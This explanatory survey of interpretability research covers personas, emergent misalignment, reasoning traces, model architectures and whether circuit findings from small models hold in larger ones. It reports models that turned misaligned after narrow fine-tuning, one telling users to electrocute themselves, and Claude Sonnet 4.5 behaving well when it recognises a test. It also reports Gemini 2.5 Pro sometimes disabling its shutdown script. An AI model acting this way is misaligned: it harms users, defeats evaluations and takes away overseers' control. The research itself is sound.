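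SAEs can break such a character down further. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used Gemma Scope 2 on the 4B chat model, which they chose partly because few models that recent have official SAEs. They report that characters the model plays keep some of the features that produce assistant-like behaviour, while characters in stories it writes do not. This finding rests on very few features, since only eight, five and two passed their filters at the three layers they examined. They confirmed their main results on Llama 3.1 8B. Fewer SAEs are available for larger models. Llama Scope, for example, does not cover the 70B model that Lu's team used.

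### Emergent misalignment and model size

Narrow training can also change a model's character. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on code with security flaws. It then gave some harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced it in open-weight models of several sizes and families by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations.

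Most of these studies fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices alongside it:

$$W' = W + s\,BA.$$

A $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries. $B$ and $A$ together have 262,144 entries at rank 32 and 8,192 at rank 1. Turner's team produced misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, which measures its input along one direction and adds a multiple of another direction to the output, so a researcher can examine the whole change directly.

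Fine-tuning also gives outside researchers some of the control they lack over pretraining, since they choose the data and its order and can save as many checkpoints as they like. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, with two seeds, and had each copy complete 240 neutral sentence openings three times. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the DeepSeek-V3.1 copy trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

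After training on insecure code, only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both seeds. Three did so with one seed and seven with neither. Misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned to write insecure code. At step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task but showed no significant misalignment. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, and much earlier. This is less surprising, because the medical advice and some of the test prompts were about harming people.

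Across the 12 models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67 for code. For medical advice, larger models also showed more misalignment, with a correlation of 0.90. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size. They trained eight models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

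$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}},$$

where $r$ is the share of answers that show it. A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5, and so does a rise from 70% to 85%.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in ability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
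| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

The deception results need particular care because 46–70% of the models' answers were already deceptive before fine-tuning, so a modest rise produces a large shift. Ministral's high average may partly reflect its loss of ability. But in 12 of the 13 cases, Domingues and colleagues also trained the models on the same prompts with good answers. This caused almost no shift, so fine-tuning alone cannot explain the results.

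The two studies disagree less than they seem to. None of Domingues's models has more than 70 billion parameters, while Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation for code depends on models with over 200 billion. Domingues and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every model, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein chose one for each. The order in the table may not be reliable either, because each combination has only one seed, and three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models gave different results with different seeds.

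The evidence that size itself matters is still weak. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, and Schreiber and Goldstein counted all of their parameters, not just those active for each token. DeepSeek-V3.1 has about 37 billion active parameters and Qwen3-235B about 22 billion, so by that measure both are smaller than Llama 3.1 70B, which became misaligned with only one seed.

Domingues and colleagues suggest that architecture may also explain why Qwen3.8 27B hardly changed. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention, and the adapters did not alter the components that move information between tokens in the other 48. The researchers did not test this explanation, for instance by adapting those components too.

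### Looking for the mechanism

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment depends on how similar a prompt is to the training data. Another explanation is that training strengthens a general "evil" persona. Before the harmful fine-tuning, they recorded six models' internal vectors for the training prompts and for 822 prompts from real users. The fine-tuned models' answers tended to be more harmful when a user's prompt was closer to the average training prompt, with an average correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead instructed a model to act evil, distance made no clear difference.

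Open-ended prompts were also closer to three of the four training datasets, and they leave more room for a harmful answer. The fourth dataset, insecure code, showed no such strong relationship, so openness cannot explain everything. The result also doesn't rule out a persona, because fine-tuning could create one that appears mainly on prompts like those in the training data.

Li and colleagues also compared the directions that separate harmful from harmless answers in different fine-tuned models. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, and −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical-advice model made it more misaligned. Training data written as requests for advice caused significantly more misalignment than the same content written as code.

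However, different directions can pass through the same components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three attention-head locations recurred across three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5 3B. Replacing the outputs of five selected heads in each version with those of the original model reduced misalignment more than replacing the outputs of other heads in the same layers. This is causal evidence, but it covers only one model and needs repeating with new training runs. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests transfer between model families, using Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

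All five of these studies include a Qwen model, three include Llama and three include Gemma. Five papers are too few to rank the families by their use across interpretability research, but peculiarities of Qwen could strongly influence what researchers believe about emergent misalignment.

Small details of the data can also mislead researchers. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples initially seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, mainly because the good and bad examples differed in length. After evening out the lengths, the team could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

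### Which sentences matter in a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer. DeepSeek made these steps public for DeepSeek-R1, and Marjanović and Patel (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that the model often returned to ideas it had already explored and that longer reasoning could make its answers worse. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so researchers who want to study its internals usually turn to smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes these as ordinary Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. A mechanism found in one of these smaller models may differ from the one that reinforcement learning produced in R1.

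In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen version to find which sentences in the reasoning determine the answer. They picked ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time and collected one right and one wrong solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

For each sentence $S$, the team had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. They kept the continuations from before it only if they began with a sentence $T$ of different meaning, and compared the final answers:

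$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\big].$$

Suppose the model answers "19" in 90% of continuations with $S$ and 40% of those without it, and answers "20" in the rest. The importance of $S$ is then $0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.9} + 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.1} \approx 0.75$. The importance would be 0 if $S$ made no difference.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20, which is wrong because the leading zero does not count. Sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal, which led to the right answer, 19, and the chance of a correct answer rose sharply at that sentence. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, missed the sentence's importance because the model had not yet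 done the calculation. Across all the solutions, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt mattered more than those that carried out calculations.

Bogdan and colleagues then looked for attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, which they call receiver heads. The same heads tended to do this across problems, and they attended more to sentences expressing plans, doubts or checks. Ablating receiver heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads. But the correlation between the attention a sentence received and its effect on later sentences was only 0.22, and a sentence's position also affects how much attention it gets. Attention can therefore suggest which sentences to test, but researchers still need to test their effects.

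### Grouped-query attention, experts and memory

Newer models also complicate methods that researchers developed on GPT-2. In GPT-2 and Pythia, every attention head has its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. With $n$ query heads and $m$ shared sets, head $i$ uses set

$$\left\lfloor \frac{i}{r} \right\rfloor, \qquad r = \frac{n}{m}.$$

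Each layer of Qwen2.5 7B has 28 query heads and four shared sets of keys and values, so $r$ is 7. Counting from zero, heads 7 to 13 share set 1. A researcher can ablate the output of head 10 alone, but removing its values disrupts all seven heads. "Ablating one head" can therefore mean two different experiments. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) shows this in a comparison of Qwen2.5 with Pythia.

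In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router chooses which of many MLPs, called experts, process each token:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top } k} g_e(x)\,E_e(x).$$

$E_e$ is an expert and $g_e$ is its weight. Suppose $k$ is 1 and the router gives two experts scores of 2.01 and 2.00. A tiny change to $x$ can send the token to the other expert, and the output may jump. Patching an earlier head may therefore change which MLP runs as well as its input. A researcher can separate these effects by repeating the experiment with the router's choices held fixed. The gradient methods that speed up circuit searches in Pythia are also less reliable here, because a gradient does not predict such a jump.

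Using fewer parameters per token saves computation but not storage. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, but a researcher has to store all 671 billion, which take up 671 gigabytes even at one byte each. Llama 3.3 70B needs about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than one 80-gigabyte graphics card can hold.

Long outputs add to this. The 14-billion-parameter model in *Thought Anchors* has 48 layers with 40 heads each. For a solution of average length (4,208 tokens), the full attention patterns have $48 \times 40 \times 4{,}208^2$ entries, or about 34 billion, and would take up 68 gigabytes. Bogdan and colleagues averaged them by sentence, which leaves about 40 million. Resampling also takes a lot of compute. Analysing one solution requires 100 continuations from each of 144 sentences. The continuations are on average half as long as the solution, so the model has to generate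 about 30 million tokens.

### What private training data rule out

Researchers cannot search private training data, however much hardware they have. Domingues and colleagues took their test questions from established benchmarks and cannot rule out that the models had trained on them. A model might then give a safe answer because it has learned that particular question. Studies of whether models detect that they are being tested have a similar problem, because a model could infer this from the situation or recognize a familiar prompt. With OLMo, researchers can at least search the training data for the question.

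Missing checkpoints make it hard to tell which training stage caused a behaviour. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured how often ten sampled answers to a question all meant the same thing. This happened on 28.5% of questions for the chat version of Qwen3 14B and 1% for the base version, which shows that post-training made the answers more alike. Alibaba has not released a checkpoint from after supervised fine-tuning alone, so the team could not tell how much of the change came from that stage and how much from later ones. A breakdown from another model family may not apply to Qwen, because the rates for the other chat models tested were much lower, at 5.5% for Llama and 1% for Mistral.

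Lu and colleagues tested whether post-training creates the Assistant Axis by steering the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the axis from the chat versions. When asked to continue "My job is to", the steered models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants. This suggests that post-training builds on helpful human characters the base model can already portray. The team could not run the test on Qwen3 32B, which has no public base version, or find out when in pretraining the axis formed in the other two models.

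Moskvoretskii and colleagues could trace how persona vectors develop during training because they used Olmo 3 7B, which has public intermediate checkpoints. Vectors for some traits could steer the model after only 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens, while the humour vector barely worked even at the end of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model. In post-training, the vectors for evil and flattery weakened mainly during preference tuning. The results were similar in Apertus 8B.

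The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones. That is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it still means the direction changed a great deal. The claim that the same direction lasts throughout training is therefore too strong. The study also shows when the vectors became usable but doesn't identify the text that produced them. Because Olmo's data are public, researchers could look for that text and retrain the model without it, which they cannot do for Llama or Qwen.

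## Which small-model findings held in larger models

Llama and Qwen are closer to the models people use, but researchers worked out most of the detailed mechanisms in GPT-2, Pythia and even smaller transformers. To find out whether a mechanism also exists in a larger model, they need to decide what would count as the same mechanism and then test for it in that model.

### What it means for a finding to carry over

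An attention head's number within its layer is arbitrary. If a researcher swapped two heads in the same layer, along with their weights, the model would compute exactly the same outputs. A claim about head 9.6 in GPT-2 small therefore can't carry over literally. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which a mechanism can match across models:

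| Axis | What matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The job a component does | Both models have heads that continue repeated sequences |
| Timing | When it develops in training | Both sets of heads appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Position | Its layer, or its relative depth | Both sets are halfway through the model |
| Relation | Its connections with other parts | Both sets read from previous-token heads in an earlier layer |
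| Geometry | Its place or shape in the space of weights or internal vectors | Both models represent numbers on a circle |

Trott treats only a match in function as strictly necessary. Matches on the other axes add confidence, and a finding can hold on one axis but not another.

To try out the scheme, Trott compared random seeds of the same model, where a finding should carry over most easily. He used nine PolyPythias seeds at each of four sizes, from 14M to 410M, and measured how much of its attention each head gave to the previous token:

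$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1).$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in a sentence and $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the attention of head $h$ from token $i$ to the token before it. A head with previous-token attention of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in a four-token sentence scores 0.8.

At every size, heads with a high score emerged around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. The average correlation between training curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. These correlations slightly overstate the match, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same step will correlate strongly. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose faster and reached higher scores.

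Position was less consistent. In the 14M model, the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, they had no clear relative depth in common beyond a tendency to peak in the middle layers. A researcher who looks for a known head in the same layer of another model could miss it, even if the two models differ only in seed. Trott measured attention patterns but did not test the most important axis, function, which is what the heads contribute to the output.

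### Circuit methods on a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied circuit methods to Chinchilla, the company's unreleased 70-billion-parameter model. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small.

The study used multiple-choice questions from six MMLU topics to examine how Chinchilla finds the letter of an answer once it knows which answer is right. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 26% when it had to give the letter, which is about chance, while the 70B model scored 68%. Because there was no small-model circuit to compare with, the study tests whether the methods carry over to the larger model rather than whether a particular circuit does.

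Because the final vector is a sum of contributions, the team could calculate each component's direct effect on the four letters from a single run, which was faster than patching thousands of components one by one. The team then subtracted the component's average effect over the four letters. If a head adds 3 to the logit of A and 1 to each of B, C and D, its net effect on A is $3 - 1.5 = 1.5$. A head that raises all four logits equally has a net effect of 0, because it doesn't help to choose between the letters.

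Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. When the team patched in these components' outputs from a prompt with a different right answer, the model recovered most of its performance on the new answer. Some of the heads, which the team calls correct-letter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. An earlier head attends to the text of the right answer and supplies information that the correct-letter heads use in their queries.

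The team suspected that the queries and keys represent a position in a list, such as "second item". On ordinary questions, it could compress them to three dimensions without harming the heads' performance, and changing the punctuation between the answers made no significant difference. But when the team replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The queries and keys therefore seem to combine a general representation of list position with something specific to A, B, C and D. The heads did not seem to help at all when the labels were numbers, but Chinchilla did badly on that version anyway, so this result is weak evidence for or against the explanation.

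Lieberum and colleagues found important components in a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small, but they examined mainly the end of the circuit and could not fully explain the heads they studied most closely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, possibly because later components compensated, as they do in GPT-2.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

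The claim that induction heads cause most in-context learning rested on ablations in small models and on correlational evidence in large ones, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledged. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with another candidate cause, function-vector heads, in 12 models: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B.

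A function-vector head carries information about which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", the model should answer "small". An induction head cannot find this answer by copying, because neither "big" nor "small" has appeared before. To find heads that carry the task, a researcher can:

1. Average a head's output over many prompts that ask for opposites.
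2. Shuffle the answers in a prompt, giving "hot: short, tall: cold, big:", so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace the head's output with the average from step 1.

The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer $y$:

$$S(a) = p(y \mid \text{shuffled},\ a := \bar{a}) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled}).$$

Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups did not overlap in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. However, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90% of all heads. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores therefore also removes some heads that encode the task.

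To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt ablated each group while sparing the top heads of the other. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as ablating random heads. Ablating the remaining function-vector heads still reduced accuracy considerably, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the 70M model, the two effects were about equal.

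The disagreement with the earlier work comes partly from different definitions of in-context learning. Olsson's team measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in the models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. Induction heads therefore help larger models use earlier text, but they do not appear to be the main mechanism for learning a task from examples.

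The two kinds of head may still be connected. In Pythia, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. Alternatively, these heads could perform both functions, with their induction scores falling as they attend more for the second function. However, removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt performance a lot, which is evidence against this second explanation.

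Ablating heads in the finished model cannot show whether it needed induction heads to develop function-vector heads. Testing this would require removing induction heads during training, which Yin and Steinhardt suggest as future work. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads appeared, and function-vector heads cannot explain this early improvement because they appeared much later.

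### Addition with angles or with many simple rules

The one-layer addition network described earlier represents numbers as angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a similar mechanism in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and modelled the internal vector for a number $a$ as

$$h_a \approx C\,\big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\big]^\top.$$

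The cosines and sines place the number on four circles, and the first term moves it along a line, so the terms together trace a kind of helix. The matrix $C$ maps this helix into the model's internal space.

To add 47 and 38 in this way, the model would add their angles on each circle. On the circle with $T = 10$, one step is 36° and only the last digits matter, so the angles are 252° and 288°. Their sum is 540°, which is the same as 180°, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle with $T = 100$, one step is 3.6°, and the angles 169.2° and 136.8° add up to 306°, the position of 85. But 185 has the same position as 85 on every circle, so the model needs the linear term to distinguish them.

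Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by activation patching. In GPT-J, patching in the real vector for the first number raised the logit of the correct answer by up to 8.34. The fitted helix raised it by 7.21, a standard linear summary of the vectors with the same number of dimensions by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. At some layers, a helix for the sum also described the vector at the end of the prompt better than a 27-dimensional linear summary did. The evidence suggests that attention heads bring the two numbers together, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

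Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs combine the two numbers, but they suspect that the MLPs use the same trigonometric identities as the one-layer network. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama, even though Llama was the most accurate of the three models, at 98.0% compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia. They suggest that Llama's different MLP design is responsible. The helix also does not fully describe how the models represent numbers. When the task was to multiply by 1.5, it did worse than the linear summary, at 5.16 compared with 6.65.

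In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue instead that language models do arithmetic with many simple rules, each implemented by particular neurons. For 47 + 38, one rule might favour numbers that end in 5 and another might favour numbers between 80 and 90. Neither rule identifies the answer alone, but 85 satisfies both. Real neurons are less tidy than this example, and one in layer 30 most strongly favours "5", "005" and "05", followed by numbers with no obvious connection, such as 948 and 891.

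The two accounts could partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that favours every answer ending in 5 follows a simple rule, and its activity repeats every ten numbers, as the helix account predicts. The accounts differ on whether such neurons add up to a single procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted helix-based formulas to about 4,600 important neurons in GPT-J, and the fitted values kept roughly 75% of the performance that the neurons' real values gave. Rules that the helix doesn't capture could account for the rest. Periodic representations of numbers clearly carry over from the tiny network to larger models, but no one has shown that a single clean algorithm for addition does.

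### Where models recall facts

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues traced factual recall in GPT models to MLPs at the last token of the subject. In their method, causal tracing, a researcher might take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" and add noise to the vectors for "Miles Davis" so that the model no longer predicts "trumpet". She then restores one component's original output in one layer and measures how much of the probability of "trumpet" returns. Later papers disagree even on whether to call these MLP layers early or mid-to-late.

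*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The test for each model used 100 facts that the model could recall. In most of the GPT and Llama models, MLPs had the largest effect, as in the original work. In Qwen2.5, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect.

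A second test gave a different answer. The team restored the subject's internal vector but kept one component at its noisy value, which blocks any recovery through that component. It did this in the layer where each kind of component had the most concentrated effect:

| Model | Loss of recovery, attention blocked | Loss of recovery, MLP blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
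| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, Qwen relies on MLPs about as much as Llama does. In a third test, the team set the attention output at the subject's last token to zero in five consecutive layers. In most Qwen models, doing this in the early layers clearly reduced the share of relevant words among the top 50 predictions.

Choe and colleagues trust the third test more, because information can travel around a single blocked attention layer. But in the second test, blocking an MLP still removes most of the recovery in Qwen, so it is too strong to say that Qwen stores facts in attention instead of MLPs. Early attention might also matter because the model has to combine the tokens of a name such as "Miles Davis" before it can recall anything about the person. Removing early attention might therefore disrupt how the model processes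 the name rather than remove a fact stored there. The team explored whether tokenization or architecture could explain the difference but reached no firm conclusion.

Some models differed from others in their own family. Early attention also mattered in GPT-2 Large and, in the third test, in Llama 3.2 3B. DeepSeek's distilled models mostly resembled the Llama or Qwen models they started from, although the 7B Qwen version gave inconsistent results. Further training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning does not seem to have changed where most of these models recall facts.

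### Counting ablations in Pythia and Qwen2.5

Larger Pythia models tend to use more components for the same task, which suggests that circuits become harder to study as models grow. Venkatesh argues that the attention design matters more than size. He compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention. For each task, he ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage:

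| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Induction | Over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recall of shared facts | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

At about 1.5 billion parameters, the comparison is 22 ablations against 6 for induction and 50 against 1 for shared facts. For the smallest Qwen model, the paper's table gives one ablation for factual recall, but its text gives eight.

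The ablation counts for Pythia and Qwen are not directly comparable. Qwen2.5 1.5B has 12 heads per layer and two shared sets of keys and values, so removing one set of values disrupts six heads. If each of the six ablations in the induction test removed a different set, they disrupted 36 heads, more than the 22 in Pythia. The facts and the wording of the prompts also differed between the two families. The "shared" facts were those that every model in a family could recall, 84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen. The choice of facts can change the count substantially. For Pythia 6.9B, the count was 93 on the shared facts but only four on all the facts it could recall.

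A more basic problem is that a single ablation may damage the whole model. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both IOI and factual recall was in layer 0, and everything the model computes later depends on that layer. If a head there does basic processing that all text needs, removing it would ruin both tasks even if the head were not part of a circuit for either. Venkatesh found that ablating heads in other layers did no such damage, but this control shows only that layer 0 is special. He does not report how the ablation affects the model's predictions on ordinary text, which would be the most useful check.

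The ablation made Qwen2.5 1.5B rank the wrong name above the correct one in IOI prompts, with the logit difference falling from 1.37 to −1.03. This looks more specific than general damage, but general damage could also explain it. The wrong name occurs twice in the prompt, so a damaged model that mostly copied frequent words would also rank it higher.

Even if the difference is real, its cause is uncertain. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that isolating the effect of the attention design would require matched models with and without shared keys and values. Llama 3.1 and 3.2 also share keys and values through grouped-query attention, yet most of the Llama models Choe and colleagues tested recall facts much as GPT models do. Sharing keys and values therefore cannot by itself explain why early attention matters so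 much for recall in Qwen.

### Why a finding may not carry over

Scale is the easiest cause to test in Pythia, because its models share their training data and most of their design. The gap between function-vector and induction heads widens with model size within Pythia, which is good evidence that scale has an effect. A small model can also be too weak to show an effect. For example, the link between a term's frequency and accuracy appeared only in Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters.

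Architecture and training are much harder to separate, because developers usually change both at once. Copy suppression hurts performance on IOI in GPT-2 small but helps in Pythia, and either could be responsible. DeepSeek's distilled models keep the architecture of their base models but add more training, and most of them recall facts in the same places as their base models. This makes later training a less likely explanation for the difference between Qwen and Llama, but differences in pretraining could still explain it.

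A finding can also fail because the evidence for it was weak in the small model. Induction heads looked more important for few-shot tasks than they were, partly because earlier ablations had also removed function-vector heads. Evidence from circuit searches can be weak too. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that different-looking Pythia circuits for copying can work in the same way, and saw the same pattern in a smaller study of subject–verb agreement. They also found that a common way of testing circuits inflates the results by including connections that are not in the circuit. If a search selects two of a head's 40 outgoing connections, the test still leaves all 40 intact. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over tests that kept only the selected connections. A researcher who finds a different circuit in a larger model should therefore first repeat the search in the small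 one.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many findings fail to generalize because researchers claim more than their evidence supports. An ablation shows that changing a component alters the model's behaviour on the tested prompts, but not that the behaviour arises only there or that the component will matter on other prompts. Some of the verdicts below are mixed because the original claim combined a well-supported part with a weaker one.

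| Small-model finding | Largest model tested | Verdict | Likely reason for any mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads form at a predictable time | Pythia 410M | Timing held across seeds; position varied | Random seed |
| The same kinds of heads perform IOI | Pythia 2.8B | Mostly held; copy suppression has the opposite effect in GPT-2 small | Architecture or training |
| Circuit methods can find and explain important components | Chinchilla 70B | Finding them held; explaining them held only in part | Explanation too simple |
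| Induction heads cause most in-context learning | Llama 2 7B | Failed for learning tasks from examples; partly held for using earlier text | Scale, and weak original evidence |
| Models add numbers by combining angles | Llama 3.1 8B | The representation held; the full algorithm remains unproven | Possibly architecture |
| MLPs at the subject's last token recall facts | Qwen2.5 14B | Held in most GPT and Llama models; early attention also matters in Qwen | Architecture or training |
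| Circuits use more components as models grow | Qwen2.5 7B | Unsettled | Architecture, training or the ablation method |

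## Choosing a model for an interpretability study

Findings from small models only sometimes hold for larger ones, so researchers disagree about which model to start with. Some prefer a small model that the field already knows well, while others prefer the most capable model whose internals they can examine, because it behaves more like the systems people use.

### The case for larger, current models

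In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's post, argues that researchers should work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and check their progress on measurable tasks. Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Existing tests had found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's internal vectors, about 8% of the model's behaviour was misaligned. This experiment would not have been possible on GPT-2 small, because that model cannot recognize a safety test.

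*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues that toy models and GPT-2 small are so artificial that a study of them may only explain quirks that do not generalize. It doesn't rule such projects out, but it asks for a stronger justification. It also recommends trying simple methods first, and notes that simple steering worked better on Sonnet than more complex methods.

Researchers do not always need access to a model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

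### The case for small models

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, gave his personal view the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares understanding a network to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once, whereas printing a few values reveals little on each run. Future AI systems may differ greatly from current ones, and Gao expects safety methods to last longer if researchers know why they work.

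Gao also argues that small models allow measurable progress. The IOI circuit contains over two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, while his team's sparse models handle tasks of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because his team trained its models to be simple. He hopes this work will lead to a fully interpretable GPT-1, which would then help with GPT-2. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet".

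One person replying to Gao questioned whether full understanding is possible. To be certain of an explanation, a researcher would have to rule out hidden structure in the rest of the network. Backup and negative heads, like those in GPT-2 small, make this hard in practice.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has tested how far full understanding reaches. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. One has 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and must give the position of the smaller. ARC also built a perfect version by hand, whose two neurons end up holding

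$$\max(0,\ x_1 - x_0) \quad\text{and}\quad \max(0,\ x_0 - x_1).$$

For the numbers 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0. The output weights turn these into scores of 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the model correctly picks the 3. The trained version makes about one mistake in 13,000, and ARC can calculate that rate from the weights without testing the model on examples.

The largest model that ARC more or less understands has 32 parameters. Another, with 432 parameters, finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time, but ARC can explain only about 5 of its 16 neurons. ARC concludes that the field should learn to understand slightly complex models before it can hope to understand language models fully. A researcher may have good reasons to choose GPT-2 small, but should not expect to understand all of it, since it has nearly 300,000 times as many parameters as the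 432-parameter model.

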